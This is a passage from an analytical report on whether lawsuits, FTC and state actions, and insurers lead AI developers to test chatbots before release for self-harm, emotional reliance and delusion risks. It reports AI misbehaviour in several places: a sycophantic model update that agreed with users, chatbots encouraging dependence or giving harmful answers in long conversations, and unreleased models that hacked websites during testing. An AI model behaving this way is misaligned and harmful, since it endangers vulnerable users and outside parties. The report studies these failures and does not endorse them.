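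Causation is even harder to prove when the user hurts someone else. Adams's estate has to show that ChatGPT contributed to her son killing her, and the shooting victim's side has to show that it contributed to a stranger's planned crime. OpenAI's position in the Florida case is much more persuasive if the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT looked harmless.

### Does free speech protect what a chatbot says?

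The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awarded by a court. It is potentially the most far-reaching defense because it could defeat negligence claims as well as product claims. Calvert argues that if it covers chatbot output, most tort suits would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which requires intent to bring about imminent lawless action. A family could rarely prove that about a chatbot.

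Conway first held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech in its defense, much as a beer seller can challenge a law on behalf of customers it may not serve. The company then had to show that its characters' words are speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. Conway said the company had not explained how the two are alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output does so "at this stage", though she could still decide otherwise later.

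The developers have a good case on this point. A reader's interest in an idea does not depend on who or what wrote it. If juries can award damages for a conversation about death, developers may stop their models from discussing suicide at all, including with a novelist, a nurse or a grieving parent. In *Garcia*, the defense warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center. In its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech advocacy group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

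Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports Garcia's argument that predictive text is not speech protected by the First Amendment, and that output this harmful would be unprotected even if it were speech. Her first point has some support from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in a 2024 social media case whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. The same question arises here because nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read.

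The plaintiffs may not need to win the whole argument, because some of the features they attack have little to do with expression. A court could require age checks or alerts to parents without restricting the ideas a chatbot can express.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for self-harm advice by assessing the model's answers. If the First Amendment protects those answers, a bad score would expose a developer to little liability, and the threat of damages would mainly encourage it to test its age checks and parental alerts.

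## Have these lawsuits changed what developers test before release?

OpenAI now tests its models for more kinds of harm to users than it did when Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025. Before a release, it checks how a model responds to signs of delusion and emotional dependence as well as suicidal thoughts, partly in long simulated conversations. But it had started much of this work before the suit. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, mainly responded by restricting what minors could do on its app.

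Developers' announcements often list pre-release tests alongside other changes. Safeguards in the product, such as parental controls, limit the harm when a model behaves badly, and monitoring after release shows the company how often that happens. A developer that fears having to pay damages could add both without testing its next model more thoroughly before release.

### What OpenAI tested before the suits

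OpenAI published its test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024). The company said that more than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model between March and June, and that self-harm was one of their topics. The only published self-harm score is for the model's answers to requests for instructions. An automated classifier judged those answers, and the model scored a perfect 1.0 in both text and speech.

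A perfect score may only mean the test is too easy. OpenAI later built harder tests from real conversations that its models had handled badly. On the harder test for self-harm instructions, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 gave acceptable answers only 80.5% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI can also learn little from testing for self-harm instructions about emotional dependence, which Adam's parents say it designed the model to encourage.

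OpenAI had noticed that danger. During early tests of GPT-4o, some users wrote to the model as if they had bonded with it, and OpenAI warned that people could become over-reliant on a model able to remember personal details. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen emotional dependence. The document containing that warning reported results from 172 hacking challenges and 100 trials of autonomous replication, but no test of emotional reliance, which OpenAI promised to study further.

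In the further study, which appeared in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The study examined a product already in use, and OpenAI did not yet require such a study before releasing the next model.

### What OpenAI has added

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company had planned to wait until its next major update, but published sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases." It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

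OpenAI mostly promised safeguards in the product that day. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it set out a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, according to its post *An update on our mental health-related work*. In May 2026, it added a feature that lets adults name someone the company may notify if it detects a crisis, as described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

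The main change to pre-release testing came on October 27, 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies", such as psychosis and mania, to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases", which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not say what score would stop a release.

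OpenAI published scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on October 3. Each score is the share of answers that an AI grader rated acceptable under OpenAI's policies, in conversations chosen for their difficulty.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
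| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: user wants instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI also reported a rise from 77% to 91% across more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI built the two new tests after the August version launched. When it ran them on that version, the model's answers were acceptable in only about a quarter of the difficult conversations about delusions and similar symptoms. The gains probably exaggerate how much ChatGPT improved for ordinary users, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models got wrong and then trained the model to do better on such cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement. The new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77%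 of the time, so even a very careful developer could not count on expert witnesses accepting its grading.

Small failure rates matter because so many people use ChatGPT. From its monitoring, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI also estimated that its recent changes had reduced undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use.

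OpenAI applied the new tests to its next models, GPT-5.1, which it released on November 12. According to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the faster of the two models did slightly worse than the October update on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released that model anyway and promised to keep investigating.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested more directly for the weakness in long conversations. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talks with the model and bases each message on the model's last answer. The grader checks all the model's answers, not just the last. On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% in these tests, compared with 92.0% for its predecessor. On the ordinary self-harm test, the score fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. OpenAI released this model too, after a trial with real users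 showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. Its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, forbids releasing a model above a set level of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI repeated the simulated conversations in May. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives self-harm scores of 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, but the newest model's failure rate of 8.7% is more than three times GPT-5.2 Instant's 2.4%. This may not be a real decline, because the scores are unstable. GPT-5.2 Instant had scored only 92.0% in March. Still, a company that compares each model mainly with the last one could let safety decline a little with each release. OpenAI did find an improvement in a slower model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did significantly better on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

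By September 2026 the tests covered subtler cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which typically no single message reveals that the user intends harm, but the whole conversation does. OpenAI also ran separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, emotional reliance and eating disorders, and the model improved on its predecessor in all six. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a further test called MentalHealthBench.

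### Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

When Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced stricter limits for minors and a pop-up message that directed users to a suicide prevention line. That December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters.

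Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a defendant would be unlikely to credit them. The ban means the company no longer has to show that those chats are safe for minors. Similarly, Viscusi and Garber found that companies in older industries sometimes responded to heavy liability by withdrawing a product rather than improving it.

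Meta changed its chatbots even though none of the main chatbot death suits named it. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its AI not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October and suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026. Meta was already defending hundreds of suits over social media, so it had good reason to fear a jury, but the Reuters report is the obvious trigger for these changes.

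Google was a defendant in *Garcia*, but the case concerned Character.AI's app, not Google's Gemini models. Google's 2025 technical reports on Gemini counted promoting self-harm as one form of dangerous content and mostly gave overall safety results relative to an earlier model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these reports whether the lawsuits changed how Google tests for self-harm.

Anthropic was not a defendant in these cases either, and it required its users to be adults. In December 2025 it nevertheless published detailed results from tests of how its models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, responded appropriately in 86% of the long test conversations, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic also added a classifier to its app that displays crisis resources when a conversation suggests the user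 is at risk.

Being sued is therefore a poor predictor of which developers expanded their tests, since OpenAI and Anthropic both did but only OpenAI was a defendant. The lawsuits may still have influenced Anthropic, which could read the complaint against OpenAI and worry about being sued itself.

### What else could explain the changes?

One likely cause is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam's death. The updated model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. Users complained and mocked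 the model's responses online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch. It also admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. OpenAI changed its pre-release testing within a week of an embarrassing failure, with no lawsuit over the update. CrowdStrike did much the same after its faulty update in 2024.

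News coverage also influenced testing. In June 2025, *The New York Times* described people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. On August 4, three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By then, the company had worked with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for complex conversations. On the day of the suit, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so it must have been measuring them for some time.

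The subject of the new tests is also a reason to doubt that the lawsuits prompted them. OpenAI added its test for delusions, psychosis and mania in October, when the best-known suit against it was about a suicide. The first large group of suits by users who blamed ChatGPT for delusions and other psychological harm came in November. But the test for emotional reliance, the simulated long conversations and the parental controls fit the Raines' complaint better.

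State attorneys general put pressure on OpenAI at almost the same time as the Raines. On August 25, the day before the suit, 44 of them warned a dozen AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. On September 5, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI that the recent deaths were unacceptable and that its safeguards had not worked. The two had unusual power over OpenAI because it was controlled by a nonprofit and needed them not to object to its planned restructuring. On October 28, the day after OpenAI expanded its baseline tests, they announced that they would not object. The sequence suggests that OpenAI had more to lose that autumn from the two officials than from the Raines' claim for damages.

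In December, 42 attorneys general sent another letter, asking 13 companies to test models for flattering and delusional output before release. This was closer to a demand for pre-release testing than anything in the Raines' complaint, but OpenAI had already added its tests by then. Federal officials had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September.

Two new state laws are another possible explanation for OpenAI's new tests, although neither requires a company to test a model before releasing it. New York's law on AI companions, passed in May 2025 and in effect since that November, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, on October 13, two weeks before OpenAI announced its tests. From January 2026, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published procedure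 for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. SB 243 also adds to the threat of litigation, because it lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### How much did the lawsuits contribute?

Liability may still have played a part in OpenAI's work in early August. After Judge Conway's ruling that May, OpenAI's lawyers could see that a claim like Garcia's might succeed against ChatGPT, and the company may have acted before anyone filed one.

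The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to separate from that of other pressures. Bonta and Jennings cited the suicide of a young Californian, which the Raines' suit had helped to publicize, and Garcia campaigned for SB 243. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that lawsuits, news and regulation reinforce each other fits these events well. But Bonta and Jennings also cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut, which the press had reported months before the estates sued OpenAI.

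A company being sued has a reason not to publicize improvements to its tests, because the plaintiff may be able to use them as evidence. California courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove negligence, but since 1974 they have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability. OpenAI still published its new tests, either because it thought the legal risk was small or because it had a stronger reason to reassure officials and customers.

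The suit probably affected the timing of the tests more than their substance. OpenAI said it was already working on better mental health benchmarks when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, and it announced the new tests less than three months later. If the tests would otherwise have taken a full year, the suit and the other events of that autumn together saved about nine months, and the lawsuits account for only part of that. The lawsuits may well have made more difference to parental controls, which OpenAI first promised on the day the Raines sued.

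This evidence justifies only a small increase in the forecast for consumer-harm testing, which Conway's ruling had raised to 36.5%. OpenAI's additions are somewhat more likely if the threat of damages will eventually produce such testing across the industry than if it will not. If they are 1.25 times as likely, the odds rise from about 0.57 to 0.72, and the forecast rises to about 42%. A larger increase would overstate the lawsuits' effect, because the attorneys general, the press and a failed update also contributed to the additions.

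OpenAI also added these tests to an existing program. That program already had graders and outside experts and regularly published its results, partly because of AI safety concerns that are absent from the counterfactual. Without those concerns, any large company would probably still have checked its chatbot for self-harm advice to protect its reputation, but it might not have had a standard set of published tests to extend. Character.AI had no comparable public testing program when Garcia sued, and a year later it chose to remove minors from its chats.

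## Can consumer-protection authorities make companies test before release?

Consumer-protection authorities can order a company to test its products before release, but usually only after the company has hurt people or made claims it cannot support. No general American consumer statute requires chatbot makers to test before release. The authorities have to rely on broad bans on deceiving consumers and treating them unfairly, and on the conditions companies accept when they settle.

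### Deception, unfairness and unsupported claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or conduct are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

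A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company claimed. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The weighing of benefits resembles the Hand formula for negligence. Sam Altman has made roughly the argument a developer would make here. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. ChatGPT's benefits are large, but if the practice in question is releasing a model without adequate tests, the only benefit to weigh is that people get the model a few weeks or months sooner.

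The rule most likely to lead to testing requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product before making the claim. The FTC established this in 1972 in a case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer sunburn treatment whose advertisements said it anesthetized nerves. The evidence a company needs depends on the product, the claim, the cost of getting the evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would expect. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally wants scientific evidence, which often means tests. A company that runs its first test after the FTC asks for evidence has already broken the rule, even if the claim turns out to be true.

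The FTC has applied this rule to a chatbot. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional.

A frontier developer that calls its model safe takes on a similar burden. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a company post saying "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A parent could reasonably read this as a factual claim. To support it, OpenAI would need something like tests of how ChatGPT answers teenagers who mention suicide or eating disorders, including late in long conversations, and would have to repeat them for each new model the claim covers. OpenAI's broader statement that safety is core to its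 mission is probably too vague to test.

A company can comply with the rule by dropping the claim instead of running the test. DoNotPay could keep selling an untested chatbot as long as it changed its advertising. A developer could likewise tell users that its model makes mistakes and promise nothing about safety. It would lose some business, since parents, schools and corporate customers want reassurance, but it might lose less than it would from a long delay.

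A company can violate consumer-protection law by staying silent about a danger. International Harvester sold tractors whose fuel could spray out and burn the driver if someone opened the tank while it was hot. The company had known of the danger for years without warning owners adequately. In 1984 the FTC ruled that this silence was unfair, though not deceptive. The unfairness test can therefore apply to a developer that makes no safety claims, although the FTC's case is much easier to make once people have been injured.

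### How Rite Aid came under an order to test

The FTC settles most consumer cases through consent orders, in which a company accepts binding conditions, often for 20 years and usually without admitting wrongdoing. These conditions can go well beyond what the statute requires of other companies. Microsoft accepted such an order over Passport in 2002.

The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the best example of imposed testing. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff to people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that thousands of the software's matches were wrong and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

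According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy, or even ask about it, before installing the software, and did not regularly check its accuracy afterward. The FTC called this unfair. It did not need to find an advertisement promising accuracy, so making few claims would not protect a company in a case like this.

The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to test any similar biometric system it might use later, both before use and at least once a year afterward, under conditions like those in its stores. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether the errors varied with characteristics such as race, sex and age. Rite Aid could not use a system whose risks it could not control. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the FTC's allegations about facial recognition.

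The same terms could be applied to a chatbot. A developer would run each new model through long conversations with simulated users in distress, measure how often it gave harmful answers, compare the results for teenagers and adults, and hold back any model whose risks it could not control. OpenAI already does most of this, but it has not published a score that would stop a release.

But the FTC acted 11 years after Rite Aid began using the software and more than three years after it stopped. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban ended, so it never had to test a new facial recognition system as the order required. The order did not bind other retailers, though their lawyers could read it as a warning.

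A company that fights the FTC in court may also get weaker terms. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to test models "adequately" might fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name particular tests, and tests of AI models go out of date quickly. If an order in 2024 had required OpenAI to run its self-harm test on GPT-4o, the model would have passed with a perfect score.

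### The FTC's questions to AI companies

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists them as Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor for harmful effects before and after they release a product. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and develop and approve characters, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). PYMNTS reports that the commissioners approved the orders unanimously.

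The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of its statute, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. Claims Journal notes that such studies can take years, but that the FTC may use the findings in investigations. The FTC had been investigating OpenAI under consumer-protection law since 2023, and two years later it still had not sued. OpenAI told Axios that it would engage constructively and answer the agency's questions directly (*OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025). Character.AI said it looked forward to collaborating.

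A company can lawfully answer that it does no testing, but it must then admit this in writing to an agency that may later sue it. The orders may therefore have encouraged testing without requiring any. OpenAI announced its expanded mental health tests less than seven weeks after the orders, although it was also under pressure from the Raines and two attorneys general.

A year later the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation became public on September 30, 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In mid-October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

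Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its stock to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

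Some of the incidents involved unreleased models that hacked websites during testing. The owners of those websites were not necessarily customers of either company, so a law about the treatment of consumers does not clearly cover them. The marketing materials may give the FTC another basis for a case. If a developer told customers that it tested its models under tight control, and it did not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive regardless of who owned the websites. The FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law when it sent the subpoenas.

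### The state suits over harm to users

States have their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, many modeled on Section 5. Kentucky brought a suit of this general kind against Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot, although Utah had sued Snap in June 2025 partly over the chatbot in its app. Some companies had begun to change their policies by that May to prepare for investigations.

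Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Four of the complaint's ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. Florida courts define unfairness more broadly than the federal statute does, to include "immoral" or "unscrupulous" practices. But the state also pleads the federal-style test of substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury.

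Unlike the families in *Garcia* and *Raine*, Florida makes testing part of its legal claims. It alleges that offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing is an unfair practice, that telling the public ChatGPT is adequately tested is deceptive, and that failing to test it adequately is negligent.

Most of the supporting facts concern GPT-4o. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned of a coming Google release, moved its own launch to the day before, and compressed months of testing into one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and employees' dismay at how the company treated it. But the framework covers catastrophic risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and a few more weeks of testing for those would not have shown whether the model made lonely teenagers dependent on it.

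The claim about deceptive testing also depends on OpenAI having boasted about its tests, which it could do largely because of the voluntary program that is missing from the counterfactual. Without that program, Florida could still have challenged the claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe, but it would have had fewer statements about testing to challenge and fewer broken internal rules to cite.

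Florida wants the court to prohibit a list of practices, including offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, but it does not ask for any particular test. A judge who granted this would in effect be ordering OpenAI to test, but an order that does not specify the tests could prove too vague to enforce, as the order against LabMD did. Florida is much more precise about the data of children under 13. It sets out the notice OpenAI must give, the parental consent it must get, and the access parents must have to the data.

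Penalties could still make a developer test. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If it counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 of these children, the maximum would be $200 million. If a developer saw a 30% chance of paying that much, and a test would let it remove the danger, the test would be worth $60 million to it, slightly more than the $55 million cost in the earlier example.

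Several other states subpoenaed OpenAI that June about users' safety. The company told Fortune (2026) that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively". On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

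Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states suing OpenAI share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. The states sued under their consumer fraud laws, and some added other claims, such as one under Montana's privacy law. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and Iowa adds a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)).

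Oregon followed on November 17 with a suit in Multnomah County for $2.035 billion. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). It also wants stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is a Democrat, so OpenAI cannot expect the pressure to end when one party loses an election.

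A court could include pre-release tests among the "safeguards" these states want, but it could also require only age checks, parental controls and warnings. Meta's settlement with the states consisted mostly of measures like these. The clearest request for testing from state officials is still the non-binding letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit. In earlier cases it had denied wrongdoing, saying that safety was a priority and that it had trained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)). After the eight states sued, it said its protections for young users were "industry-leading" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and had introduced a version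 of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also called for industry-wide state policies. That request is reasonable, because an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to release untested models sooner.

### Why the pressure is weaker than it looks

Consumer-protection authorities usually act only after a model is released. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Florida sued just over two years later, by which time the company had removed the model from ChatGPT. The FTC told the Senate that it investigates wrongdoing and then sues if it believes a company is breaking the law (FTC, 2026). It can act against a practice that is likely to cause injury but hasn't yet done so, but it would need evidence of the danger. If the developer hasn't tested the model, there may be very little evidence until someone gets hurt.

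Federal penalties for a first offense are also limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover consumers' money. It can still recover money by slower routes or for breaches of specific rules, such as those on children's data. A company that breaks an existing order, however, faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order it had accepted in 2012. Federal penalties are therefore a weaker threat to a developer releasing its first dangerous product than to a company already under an FTC order.

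Priorities at the FTC change with its leadership. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected to punishing the maker of a tool for what its users might do with it. By December 2025 he was chair, and the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. Less than a year later, Curi found that the administration had become more aggressive and that Ferguson echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. A developer planning a model two years ahead could not have predicted which of these approaches it would face.

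The agency is also small for its job, with roughly 1,200 employees in 2025 to cover both consumer protection and competition in most of the economy. State attorneys general partly make up for this. There are many of them, from both parties, and they can combine staff or hire private law firms, as Florida did against OpenAI. Many can also collect penalties for a first offense.

European consumer law comes closer to a general duty to look for dangers. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required manufacturers to analyze a consumer product's risks before selling it. But a risk analysis can be much less demanding than a test of the finished product, and it is not settled how far the regulation covers software sold without a device.

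For the forecast, American authorities provide another way to reach consumer-harm testing if private damages do not. The chance that damages would lead most leading developers to run such tests within ten years stood at about 42%. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities would bring it about in the remaining cases. The combined chance is

*P* = 0.42 + 0.58 × *q*

A *q* of 20% raises the forecast to about 54%. Rite Aid's order and the sums the states are demanding are reasons to go higher. But the private and public suits involve the same deaths and many of the same legal arguments, so if the families fail, the states will often fail too. Even a state that wins may settle for parental controls, and its order would bind only the company it sued.

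## When have insurers made companies test?

Insurers have sometimes got manufacturers to test products before selling them. The clearest case is electrical goods, which a laboratory funded by fire insurers began testing in Chicago in 1894. But in more than two decades of selling cyber insurance, insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires to find out how well their clients protect their computers.

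A liability insurer cares about a danger only if it may have to pay for the damage, so insurance adds no pressure to test where courts would award nothing. If courts would award damages, insurance can strengthen or weaken that pressure.

### How insurers influence their clients

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Once a client has paid its premium, each prevented accident saves the insurer a payout. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its competitors.

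An insurer can adjust its prices or send inspectors. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine landfills. An insurer can also refuse to cover a client until it takes a precaution, which is a serious threat to a company that cannot operate without a policy. Insurers can also jointly pay for safety research that no single client would fund.

Product liability insurers are the closest match for AI developers' insurers. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, these insurers collect details of how a manufacturer designs and inspects its products, and some offer to review its designs, quality controls and warnings. This doesn't show how many manufacturers ran tests they would otherwise have skipped.

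Moral hazard works against all of this. Take the earlier example of a test that costs $55 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, and suppose that courts would make the company pay for all the harm. An uninsured company would run the test. Now suppose it buys a policy and keeps only a share *d* of its losses. Let *s* be the share of the insurer's savings from the test that comes back to the company as a lower premium. The test is then worth

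*G* = [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*] × $100 million

to the company. If it keeps 20% of its losses and the premium takes no account of testing, *G* is $20 million and the company skips the test. If the insurer checks the results and passes on half of its savings, *G* is $60 million and the company runs it. Even an insurer that passed on everything would only restore the $100 million incentive that the company had before it bought the policy.

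Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a similar objection in 2022, replying to Ben-Shahar and Logue. They argue that most of what insurers do only reduces the carelessness that insurance itself causes. In their view, an insurer counts as a regulator only if it makes its clients safer than they would be without insurance.

Trout cites studies of drivers with mixed results. One found strong evidence that car insurance makes people drive less carefully. In another, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to clients who would rather not be monitored.

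### When insurance could make companies safer

Trout's 2025 framework is meant to predict when an insurer can do more than limit damage. He works at an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, but he finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

According to Trout, an insurer cannot improve on a company's level of care if courts and customers already make the company take the right amount. Without insurance, a company takes too little care if it could not pay for the worst accident it might cause, if competitors would copy its safety research, if it expects a government rescue, or if its founders are overconfident. Whether an insurer corrects these problems depends on the client, the risk, the type of insurer and the competition the insurer faces.

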